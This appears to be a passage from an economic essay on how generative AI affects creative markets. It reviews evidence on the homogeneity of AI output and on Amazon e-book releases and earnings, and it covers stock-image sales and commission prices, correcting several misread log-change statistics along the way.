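The earlier cases leave open the more pessimistic possibility that people could get tired of a whole kind of art. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image model that could redraw any photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and social media filled up with the results. Erik Hoel tried it on a family photo and was delighted, but by the third picture felt "a creeping sadness". In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* (2025), Hoel compares this to semantic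 satiation, in which a word repeated many times stops seeming to mean anything. Hoel thinks that enough copies, even imperfect ones, make the originals feel less meaningful too.

If Hoel is right, this threatens artists in a way the models of competition don't include. In those models, a film keeps its price if viewers like it much more than the alternatives. But if viewers tire of the style, they become less willing to pay for the film, even if they never accept an imitation in its place.

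Scott Alexander replied in *The Colors of Her Coat* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that this has happened many times. Medieval painters saved ultramarine, a blue made from stone mined in Afghanistan, for the robes of the Virgin Mary. Chemists later learned to make it cheaply, and people now walk past entirely blue canvases with little interest. Opera lovers once crossed Europe to hear Enrico Caruso, and then the phonograph let them hear him at home twenty times a day.

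Alexander agrees with Hoel that the loss of wonder is real, and doubts that new art forms will always make up for it, since AI might devalue those too. But Alexander can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph, and argues that individuals can still choose to pay close attention to what has become common.

This disagreement is about enjoyment, which is a separate matter from prices. Listeners grew used to hearing any singer at any time, yet they spend billions of dollars a year on recordings. However, Alexander writes that the camera ruined the trade in realistic portraits and city views, and that painters moved on to Impressionism and Cubism. So cheap images can destroy the market for one kind of picture while painting survives.

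Hoel's evidence is mostly how Hoel and some others felt during one craze. Semantic satiation passes quickly once a person stops repeating a word, and nobody has shown that a culture behaves the same way. The comparison also depends on repetition. If AI works were as varied as human ones, a large number of them would be no more tiring than a large library.

### Do AI works resemble one another?

Language models left to their defaults tend to write similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories that ten models wrote from 44 Reddit writing prompts with stories that people had posted. For each story, a program picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. When only one of the two came from the same source as the first story, the program picked that one 74% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models.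 It did so only 31% of the time for human stories, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Human judges checked 100 of these comparisons and agreed with the program 82% of the time. The leading models' stories resembled a typical human story but varied less than stories by different people.

Longer fiction gives a similar result. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions that five models wrote from the same premises, at about 5,000 words each. It scored every story on 304 features, most of them choices about plot, characters and time. The AI stories clustered together. They tended to explain their themes and keep to one tidy plot, while human authors used more flashbacks and left their heroes' choices more morally ambiguous. Human stories averaged 0.71 and AI stories 0.49 on a scale from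 0 to 1 for how unusual a story's combination of choices was.

There is similar evidence for images. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) compared the situations that people and four image models chose to illustrate values such as success. People's choices were as varied as an even spread across 15.2 situations, while the average model's were as varied as an even spread across 3.5. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) also say that image models often produce similar pictures. They test for this by asking for something simple, such as an apple, and checking whether details like its color vary.

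Some well-known evidence that language models give similar answers is weaker than it looks. A widely cited 2025 paper claimed that the models form an "Artificial Hivemind". Its main example was that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time produced only two main ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found that 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained many different ideas. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas passed the original paper's threshold for similarity, because both answered the same question. The models' answers passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but the original paper never measured how similar people's answers would be.

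The variety of the work also depends on how people use the models. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which raters judged individual stories more creative when writers had AI help, but the stories were more alike. In the two randomized trials of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working and recovered much, but not all, of the lost variety.

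Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Stories were most alike when people copied what one model wrote. When the AI only suggested ideas and people did the writing, stories were almost as varied as without AI, and the scientific hypotheses people invented in a second task were more varied. Using five models with a range of personas also increased variety in most cases.

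Their formula shows what happens when human and AI works share a market. Let x be the share of works made with AI. If D stands for the average difference between two works, then the diversity of the whole collection is

(1 − x)² D(human, human) + x² D(AI, AI) + 2x(1 − x) D(human, AI)

Suppose two human works differ by 0.6 on average, two AI works by 0.4, and a human work and an AI work by 0.7. Diversity, measured as the average difference between two works picked at random, is 0.6 with no AI works. If AI makes 30% of the works, diversity rises slightly to 0.62, because AI works are unlike human ones. At 70% it falls to 0.54, and at 100% to 0.4. A moderate amount of AI work can therefore make a catalog more varied, and in this example AI reduces variety only when it makes more than half of the works.

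AI-generated books already make up more than half of new e-books on Amazon, but sellers who want variety have ways to get it. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had a model imitate prize-nominated fiction and gave it a different author biography for each text. The average similarity between texts fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and within genres the AI texts were more varied than the human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied metaphors by changing the prompt. Thennal D K and Hatzel had less success with plots. Raising the models' randomness made little difference, and neither did telling them what to avoid. Giving a model something new to work from seems to increase variety more than telling it to be different.

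If AI novels are nearly interchangeable, they compete hardest with one another, so their prices should fall furthest. A human novel that is unlike them is more protected from that competition, unless someone sets out to imitate it.

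## What has happened to the earnings of novels on Amazon?

Amazon's Kindle store is a good place to test whether abundance has cut what novels earn, because anyone can publish there. Two groups of researchers have checked large numbers of its new books for AI text and compared how well the books did. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel studied e-books of every kind and estimated readership from customer ratings. Chakrabarty and colleagues had daily sales figures, but only for self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers.

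Reimers and Waldfogel counted new books by searching Amazon for English-language e-books released in each month from 2020 to 2025. They found about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 by late 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports about 120,000 a month by late 2022, so the rise began slightly before ChatGPT.

According to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), Amazon said its internal figures did not show a tripling, but it would not share them. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the number of US self-published books with an ISBN rose by 38.7% in 2025, less than the 67% increase in Reimers and Waldfogel's total for Amazon.

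Releases of novels grew less than releases of some kinds of nonfiction. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases grew 9.1-fold for travel books and 5.3-fold for self-help, compared with 3.1-fold for romance, 2.9-fold for mysteries and thrillers, and 2.5-fold for science fiction and fantasy. Releases in Amazon's broad "literature and fiction" category grew by only about 30%.

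### Which books contain AI text?

Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of more than 50,000 books through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. It flagged almost none of the books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. For later years, the number of books it flagged was close to the growth in releases since 2022, as one would expect if AI caused that growth.

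Combining their AI shares with their release totals gives these approximate numbers, in millions of e-books:

| Year | All releases | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.3 | almost none | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

People therefore released about as many books without AI text in 2025 as they had released in total in 2022. Many of those authors probably still used AI in some way. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% said they used it to help with their work. A detector can't be used to identify a novel that a person wrote from a plot suggested by a chatbot.

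The AI share is lower for fiction than for most nonfiction. Travel and computer books have the highest shares, while romance and general fiction have some of the lowest. Religious books also seem to contain a lot of AI text. The detection company Originality.AI flagged 63% of about 2,000 recent religious titles on Amazon (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*).

### Do people read the AI books?

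People read books with AI text much less than books written by humans. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release, and found that books with AI text typically had 61% fewer than other books released in the same month and category. The AI books also had worse sales ranks and lower star ratings.

Ratings are an imperfect substitute for sales figures. In a separate set of e-books with known sales, the correlation between log ratings and log sales was about 0.4 one month after release and 0.6 after seven months. Ratings can therefore be used to compare large groups of books, but they are a poor guide to the sales of any single title.

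Most of the gap comes from who uses AI. In eight smaller categories, Reimers and Waldfogel could follow authors from book to book. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for those who started earlier. Among the earlier authors, the less successful used AI more.

In these categories, AI books from 2023 received 89% fewer ratings than human ones, but only 35% fewer than other books by the same author. By 2025 these gaps had narrowed to 78% and 29%. Reimers and Waldfogel credit improving models for the smaller gap within each author's work, but the margins of error are so wide that the difference between 35% and 29% could be chance. The change from 89% to 78% is clearer, and happened partly because better authors had begun using AI.

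The growth in releases has not improved the best new books. In categories where releases grew fastest, people read each month's top 200 books no more than before, but they read lower-ranked ones more. The earlier normal-curve example gave roughly the same result. In their January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the 100th most popular new book in a category averages about 2,300 copies sold or borrowed over five years, and the 1,000th about 400. A few big sellers raise these averages, and the median for the 1,000th book is 57.

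### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could raise consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. The 7% figure for 2025 given earlier comes from their May revision. The estimates differ mainly because Reimers and Waldfogel changed what they were comparing.

In January they had not yet tested any books for AI text, so they compared whole periods. They estimated how much readers would gain if every existing book had come from the 2023–2025 market instead of the 2020–2022 market. With the same number of books, readers would be 13% worse off, because the average newer book was less popular. With the actual numbers of releases, 6.7 million in the later period and 3.6 million in the earlier one, readers would be 21% better off. The "quarter to a half" came from doubling and tripling the earlier number of books, which gave gains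 of 24% and 53%.

These simulations drew their extra books from everything released in 2023–2025, and the later AI tests imply that about 60% of those books were human-written. Tripling the total with that mix would give readers 1.8 times as many human-written books as before AI, but authors actually released only about a tenth more. Based on how quickly surplus grows with the number of books in the January results, the extra human books, most of which don't exist, would alone account for about two-thirds of the 53% gain.

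In May, Reimers and Waldfogel instead compared each year's releases with the same releases without the AI books. By this measure, AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure falls to 3.2% if readers see books as very similar, and rises to 9.8% if they see them as more distinct.

Even the 7% covers only the benefit readers get from books released that year. They can also choose from everything published earlier, so AI has added a smaller percentage to the benefit they get from all books.

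In the latest revision of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) describe the gain as modest. They replaced "Quality" with "Usage" in the title, which better describes what ratings measure. They also report that authors who were active before AI now release more books, but about as many without AI text as before, so the additional books must contain AI text.

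### What each novel earns

To measure what novels earn, Chakrabarty and colleagues randomly sampled self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding those with almost no sales. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales data for about 500,000 Kindle titles, which make up around 95% of the copies sold. The researchers obtained the full text of 14,419 novels and ran every chapter through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

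The table groups the novels by how much of their text the program flagged. It covers pre-orders and about the first 90 days on sale. The last column divides each group's share of revenue by its share of titles, so the average novel in the sample scores 1.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Revenue per title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 1.15 |
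| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 0.47 |

Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles and earned 11.3% of the revenue. On average, they earned about half as much as novels with no AI text. Novels that were mostly AI earned the least, while those that mixed AI and human writing earned nearly as much as the sample average. Nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI, according to Rogelberg.

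In the earlier example of free entry, readers chose each original novel 100 times as often as each AI title. If they chose each original only twice as often, it would earn just twice what an AI title costs to make. The real gap must be wider, since the sample leaves out the many AI books that hardly sell. Still, popularity protects an ordinary self-published novel much less than it protects a bestseller.

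In the sample, novels with more than 25% AI text rose from almost none of the copies sold in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The sample excludes everything published before 2023 and nearly everything from traditional publishers, so AI's share of all Kindle fiction sales is smaller.

### Why the headline comparison exaggerates the fall

In their most widely quoted result, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of novels selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Holloway mistook these multiples for percentages in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, a news summary for self-published authors, and reported that titles had grown by almost 20% and sales by less than 10%.

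The multiples imply that revenue per selling novel fell by 54%, but much of that fall would have happened without AI. New books usually sell best, and every novel in the sample was new in the first quarter because the sample leaves out older books. Three years later, most of the novels in the sample were old.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. In the first quarter, the 100 novels earn $100,000. By the 13th quarter, 1,300 novels earn $340,000, an average of about $260. The number of novels has grown 13-fold and revenue only 3.4-fold, even though each new novel earns as much as before.

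The stronger evidence compares novels at the same age, using what each earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days. Between 2023 and 2025, this average launch revenue per novel fell in six of the eight genres. It rose by 21% in the fantasy and horror group and by 4% in science fiction.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only novels with no AI text. Average launch revenue still fell in seven of eight genres. Fantasy and horror was again the exception, with 35% growth. Adding many poorly selling AI books would lower the overall average even if human authors earned as much as before, but that can't explain a fall among human-written novels.

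Books that sell poorly can still hurt other books by making them harder to find. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that AI titles matching the same search terms can push a lesser-known author's novel out of Amazon's lists of related books. This is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because they had no data on what Amazon recommended to shoppers.

### Did AI cause the decline?

Launch revenue rose in 2024, for novels with and without AI text, before falling in 2025. The share of AI novels was already growing in 2024, but dilution depends on the total number of books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that total releases grew by only 5% in 2024 and then by 67% in 2025, so the timing is fairly consistent with AI reducing revenue through dilution, although their totals include nonfiction.

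The rise in fantasy revenue is harder to explain. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that AI reached the fantasy and horror group later and to a lesser extent than other genres, so the rise is consistent with AI causing the losses elsewhere. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that releases of science fiction and fantasy also grew 2.5-fold. If revenue per fantasy novel still rose, readers' spending on the genre must have grown faster than the supply. Fantasy may have become more popular, and other genres less so, for reasons unrelated to AI.

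In science fiction, AI novels joined the top sellers especially quickly. Launch revenue fell for the genre's human-written novels but rose slightly for the genre as a whole, which looks more like AI books taking sales from human ones than like too many books sharing too little money.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared genres and months with different amounts of AI. Novels with no AI text held 88% of the places in a weekly top 25 where AI novels were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Much of this difference arises because human novels make up a smaller share of the catalog where AI novels are more common, so they would hold fewer top places even if each sold as well as before.

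It is also uncertain whether human-written novels have become less likely to stay at the top. The share that kept their places from one quarter to the next fell to about 28% but later recovered to 62%.

The mix of authors in the human-written group could also have changed. If more beginners published their first novels in 2025, average revenue would fall even if no existing author earned less. Comparing the same authors' revenue over several years would help to rule this out. The study tracks how authors' output changed after they began using AI, but its main revenue comparison is between different groups of books.

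Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, makes it hard to estimate authors' incomes from the revenue figures. The sales data do not separate borrowed copies from bought ones, and the researchers calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price. Any borrowed copy in the data therefore counts as a full-price sale, although Amazon pays the author for it from a subscription pool. If borrowing became more or less common between 2023 and 2025, authors' incomes changed by a different amount from measured revenue.

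Human novels' lead over AI novels, as a share of sales, was about 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more of the books were in Kindle Unlimited. This may be because subscribers are more willing to try an AI novel when it costs them nothing extra. But Chakrabarty and colleagues do not claim that the subscription caused the difference, since they compared only eight genres, which also differ in many other ways.

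### How much could detector errors matter?

In tests on more than 500,000 texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts as AI and missed 0.14% of AI texts. A human novel is therefore very unlikely to land in the group with more than 25% AI text by chance, because Pangram would have to wrongly flag over a quarter of its passages.

False alarms affect the group with no AI text more, since a single one removes a novel from it. If the 0.04% rate applied to every passage and a novel had 200 passages, about 8% of wholly human novels would be placed in the group with a little AI text. That may partly explain why novels in that group sell almost as well as the sample average.

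Detectors may also repeatedly flag the same authors by mistake if their style resembles a model's. The Week's *When bots write books* describes novelists who were angry that detectors had flagged their writing. One of them, Rene Denfeld, suggested that this is what happens when AI companies train their models on stolen books.

Undetected AI novels could distort the results more. Successful AI authors have good reason to edit out phrases typical of a model, and the tests may not reflect how well a carefully edited novel escapes detection. If 10% of the novels from 2025 classified as human were AI novels that earned half as much as the rest, the group's average earnings would be 5% lower even if no human author had lost any income.

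These problems make the size of AI's effect uncertain, but they do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues left out novels that had never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million. Older novels had more time to reach it, so the 2023 group probably includes more weak sellers than later groups, and launch revenue may have fallen more than the study measured.

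### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' figures for how common AI books are aren't directly comparable, because they covered different books and counted AI text differently. Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in 53% of e-books released in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 37% of the novels they studied contained some AI text and 20% were more than a quarter AI. They looked only at genre fiction, included books from as far back as 2023 and left out those that barely sold.

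They also do not conflict over who gains and loses. Readers can gain 7% while revenue per book falls, as in the invented market of 1,000 novels at the start. Chakrabarty and colleagues themselves say that readers may benefit from greater variety and that the overall effect on society is unclear.

The two studies disagree mainly about human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that people read the typical one about as much as before, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that launch revenue fell in seven of eight genres. Their different ways of averaging may explain part of the disagreement. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithms of ratings, which reflects the typical book well. Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged dollars, and a few bestsellers bring in a large share of those. If AI novels took sales mainly from the most popular human novels, average revenue could fall a lot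 while the typical book's readership barely changed.

The periods also differ. For their newest books, Reimers and Waldfogel had to project six years of ratings from only a few months of data, and this projection could hide a recent decline. The 90 days of actual sales are better evidence of novelists' earnings, though they come from a narrower part of the market.

Reimers and Waldfogel also conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already active, because those authors are releasing more books than before. This is good evidence that AI has not reduced the amount of human work, but it shows little about whether AI has reduced sales of that work. Authors who publish more books can still earn less from each, and may publish more for that reason. They may also keep writing for years after it stops paying well.

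### What the most prolific AI authors earn

Coral Hart, the romance writer mentioned earlier, gave newer figures in an interview published as The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She said she had published 371 titles since February 2025, which is about one every 40 hours, and had earned more than $1 million so far in 2026.

That comes to about $2,700 per title for just under ten months. Some of the titles came out during the year and had little time to sell, but others had been on sale since 2025. If the total includes any of what Hart earns from training other authors, the books earned less.

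Hart also estimated that she had sold more than a million books, or about 2,700 per title if they were all AI-written. That is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report in February 2026 of about 50,000 copies. She would have needed to sell about 3,700 copies a day from then until October to reach a million. The total may include the several dozen books she wrote without AI in her previous 14 years in publishing. Her $1 million estimate is also self-reported, but it is a more useful guide to what the AI business earns.

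The best-selling AI novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample earned far more per title:

| | Titles | Money | Average per title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Hart, January to October 2026 | 371 | $1 million earned by the author | $2,700 |
| Top AI author in the sample, one year | 8 | $1.7 million at consumer prices | $212,500 |
| Top AI novel in the sample, first year | 1 | $643,000 at consumer prices | $643,000 |

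The last two rows show sales before Amazon takes its share. If every copy was bought at a 70% royalty, the top author would have received about $150,000 per title, 55 times Hart's average. Eight of the 15 highest-earning authors of AI novels sold more than $400,000 worth in a year. Publishing hundreds of books is therefore not the only way to make money with AI, or the best one.

The people in the table are all exceptional, and the averages don't show how much earnings vary between their titles. One of Hart's novels reached Amazon's top 100, so many of the others must have earned well under $2,700.

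Hart chooses many of her subjects through market research, and writes the concept, the characters and a chapter outline. After the models write and revise a draft, a human proofreader corrects it and removes any remaining signs of AI. When she began, she could generate only a paragraph at a time, but current models let her draft the whole book in one sequence.

Hart earns an average of $2,700 per title, so she has no financial reason to slow down. Generating a novel's text costs about $19, so even after paying a proofreader she would probably profit from titles that earn a small fraction of that average. She has already taught her method to several hundred people. As others learn it, they will compete for the same readers, which should push her average earnings down.

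So far, most authors who try AI have not gone on to mass-produce novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors for up to a year after their first novel with more than 25% AI text, and only 311 published more per month than before. Of the 385 who released further AI novels, 287 increased their output. The most productive quarter of those 385 released about 60% of the additional AI novels.

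The best-selling AI novels also seem to borrow more from existing books than the best-selling novels without AI text do. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched for rare expressions, meaning phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web pages. One example was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-selling AI novels, 38% in the 50 top-selling novels without AI text, and 19% in 200 literary books that had won or been nominated for awards.

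Among the top 200 AI novels, those with more of these phrases earned more. There was no clear relationship for human novels, but the difference between AI and human novels was not quite statistically significant. If imitation does help AI novels sell, that supports the earlier argument that a close copy harms a book more than many unrelated titles do. But the measure cannot show that any AI novel copied a particular book, and human bestsellers score high, which suggests that genre fiction reuses many phrases anyway.

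### The price of an e-book

AI has not made e-books noticeably cheaper. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether prices fell as more books entered a category, and found no statistically significant effect.

The average price of the genre novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied seems to have risen. Between early 2023 and early 2026, quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold and copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so revenue per copy increased by about a fifth. The early figures cover only new releases, which authors often discount, so some of the increase could come from changes in which novels were selling, but the average price clearly did not collapse.

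In the same sample, AI novels (those with more than 25% AI text) brought in only about 8% less per copy than novels with no AI text. The top-selling AI novel averaged $8 a copy, well above the 99 cents that many self-published authors charge.

The price difference between AI and human books seems much larger across all e-books. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, the average AI book cost about $8 and the average human one about $16.50. But they sampled equal numbers from every category, so expensive law and medical books count as much as romances, and AI books are most common in other categories.

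The logit model predicts steady prices and lower revenue per title. Seeing both doesn't prove that readers' tastes follow that model, because Amazon's royalty rules would also discourage authors from charging less than $2.99.

Reimers and Waldfogel report that Kindle Unlimited costs $12 a month and that about half of the e-books in their sample were available through it at the start of 2026. Its library has grown from 600,000 titles in 2014 to more than 5 million items, including audiobooks and magazines. A large increase in new books can therefore make the subscription better value without changing any listed price.

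### Novelists with traditional publishers

Novelists earned little from their books even before AI. A 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, found that the median full-time author made $10,000 from books in 2022. Nicorvo's $40,000 advance was good by that standard, but it came to less than $9 an hour. These figures are a baseline for measuring AI's effect, but any later fall in earnings would have to be separated from the pressures that already kept writers' pay low.

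Almost all the sales evidence so far comes from self-published novels, which face the most direct competition from AI-generated books. Bookshops and traditional publishers still select what they sell, and The Week reports that human authors continue to dominate the bestseller charts. It also describes Jess Michaels, who has released 117 historical romances since 1999, most of them self-published, and now finds it harder to attract readers. Michaels says sales fell steeply as ChatGPT improved, according to Holloway. One author's sales can fall for many reasons, but someone with so many books and an established audience should be better protected than most.

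Any effect on traditionally published novelists would take longer to appear. A publisher agrees to an advance before the book comes out, and the author keeps it even if the book sells badly. Weaker sales would reduce royalties only for authors whose books had earned back their advances. Other authors would lose income later, when publishers offered less for their next novel or turned it down.

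## What has happened to the price of images?

The evidence so far suggests that AI has reduced stock libraries' sales but not their prices, and has lowered fees for simple commissions.

Most of the research uses difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in an outcome in markets that AI reached and subtracts the change over the same period in similar markets that it did not reach. The result is AI's effect, as long as the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

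### Stock pictures at a fixed price

Goldberg and Lam could use this method because the stock library they studied allowed AI pictures in only some of its markets. In December 2022 the library announced that sellers could offer AI pictures as long as they labeled them, and the rule took effect six months later. It did not allow AI pictures that show real brands or illustrate the news. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a market and compared terms such as "tennis ball", where AI pictures could appear, with 395 brand names such as Starbucks, where they could not. Their data cover 3.3 million pictures by about 62,000 artists.

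In the 2025 version of their paper, Goldberg and Lam summarize the results as 88% more active sellers, 78% more new pictures and 39% more sales. Waikar (2025) gives the same figures in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article for Stanford's business school. The figures for pictures and sales are too low because they are changes in natural logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. A log change of b multiplies a quantity by e^b. The log change in new pictures was 0.786, so the number rose by 119%, as Goldberg and Lam write later in the paper. Sales rose by 48%.

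The talk abstract *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised estimates, which the table compares with the converted figures from 2025.

| Effect of admitting AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Pictures sold | +48% | +82% |
| New pictures made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers not using AI | −22% | −29% |
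| Sales of pictures made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The estimates for human work changed fairly little, but those for total sales and total sellers changed a lot. Human artists therefore clearly lost sales, but it is much less certain how much the market as a whole grew.

The library kept its fixed price when AI arrived, so the study can't show whether AI would lower prices in a market where sellers could undercut one another. It does show crowding out, because people made and sold fewer non-AI pictures once AI pictures were coming in.

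When the price is fixed, artists lose money because fewer of their pictures sell. Before AI, about 24% of new pictures in the open markets sold. Goldberg and Lam give the example of a customer who pays $30 a month for ten pictures, which earns the artist about $1 for each picture used. If a picture that sells does so only once, as they assume most do, a new picture earned its maker an average of 24 cents. The chance that a new human-made picture would sell then fell by 5.6 percentage points, which lowers the average to about 18 cents.

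The effect on customers' spending is harder to work out. Subscribers who haven't used up their monthly allowance can download more pictures at no extra charge, so extra sales may bring in little extra revenue. The data also record only whether a picture has ever sold, so one that sold 500 times counts the same as one that sold once.

In the 2026 version, sales of human-made pictures and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same percentage, so sales per remaining artist hardly changed. But Goldberg and Lam found signs that the artists who left had been making less appealing pictures. Goldberg told Waikar that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". Losing weaker sellers should have raised average sales per artist. Since the average hardly changed, a typical artist who stayed probably sold less than before. Some of the artists who dropped out of the count may have switched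 to AI and stayed on the site.

The decline in human work began before the library had accepted any AI pictures. In the six months between the announcement and the new rule, artists' output fell by 14% in the open markets relative to the brand markets. Some artists may have left in protest or because they expected to lose sales. Competition from outside the library is another possible cause, since customers could already use Midjourney to generate a picture of a tennis ball, but not a genuine photograph of a Starbucks. AI would therefore have hurt the open markets more than the brand markets even if the library had banned AI pictures.

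AI took over most completely in small markets for niche subjects. Human artists' output fell less in markets for pictures of people (17%) than in markets for other subjects (23%), even though total output grew faster in the markets for pictures of people. The library requires signed permission from anyone recognizable in a picture, which Goldberg and Lam suggest gives photographers of real people a way to set their work apart.

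In 2025 they reported that AI made the selection of pictures more varied, but they have since partly changed their minds. The 2026 abstract describes AI pictures as heavily concentrated in certain kinds of image, which may limit their value, and finds that human artists have moved into niches. This fits earlier evidence that image models tend to produce similar pictures.

### Fewer downloads at the same price

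Shutterstock's recent results show a similar loss of sales in dollars. Its revenue from pictures and other content was $158.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 19% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Paid downloads fell from 111.7 million to 90.9 million, and subscribers from 1.06 million to 890,000. Revenue per download was therefore about $1.74, almost the same as a year earlier. Total revenue fell more, by 33%, because the data and services business, which includes licensing content to AI developers, shrank by 76%.

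This average can miss a fall in price because it leaves out customers who have left. Someone who used to pay $1.74 for a picture and now generates one for 12 cents pays 93% less, but Shutterstock's accounts don't include that saving. Some of the lost customers probably moved to other libraries instead. Adobe Stock may have gained some, but Adobe does not report Adobe Stock's revenue separately.

Photographers lose income when downloads fall, even if the price per download is steady. If Shutterstock still pays contributors the same share of revenue, together they earned about 19% less from content sales than a year earlier.

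Getty Images filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but its sales have held up better than Shutterstock's. Revenue in the second quarter was $229.1 million, down 2.5% from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026). The chief executive said business with large companies was growing, and the weakness was in the agency business and at iStock, Getty's cheaper library.

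Getty's managers blame part of iStock's trouble on generative AI, which they say has reduced the search engine traffic that used to bring in new customers, according to CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. They don't attribute it to customers generating their own pictures. Getty stopped accepting AI-generated uploads in September 2022, which spared its photographers the kind of competition that Goldberg and Lam studied. But the ban can't stop customers from making pictures elsewhere or help new customers find the site.

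Getty's bankruptcy stems mostly from debt. The company owed about $1.46 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*), and interest on its two largest bond issues alone came to about $98 million a year. A failed merger with Shutterstock had cost it more than $100 million. Getty abandoned the deal in July after the UK's competition regulator required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business (Everything-PR, 2026, *Getty Shutterstock Merger Ends After UK CMA Condition*).

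Getty has asked the court to let it keep paying photographers as usual. Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026) announces that the two will invest up to $533 million. The investors evidently don't expect the pictures to become worthless soon, though they may be wrong.

### Commissions after the NovelAI leak

Commissions are a better place to look for falling prices, because each job has its own fee. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied Mihuashi, China's leading website for commissioning art. On October 6, 2022, hackers leaked an image model specializing in anime that the US service NovelAI had put on sale three days earlier. Anyone who downloaded it could generate pictures for free. The researchers compared commissions for tachie, full-body drawings of anime characters,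 with commissions for wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to make well.

The average price reportedly fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These three figures can't all be right. Revenue is average price multiplied by orders, and 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.80, so revenue should have fallen by about 20%.

The explanation is that Zhang and colleagues also read log changes as percentages. With changes this large, the error matters much more than it did for stock pictures:

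| | Log change | Percentage reported | Percentage after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | +1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | +0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The average price roughly halved, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by about three-quarters. These figures are consistent with each other. Revenue is price times orders, so the log changes in price and orders add up to the log change in revenue (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567). Converted from logs, price changed by a factor of 0.53 and orders by 3.35, which multiply to about 1.76 for revenue.

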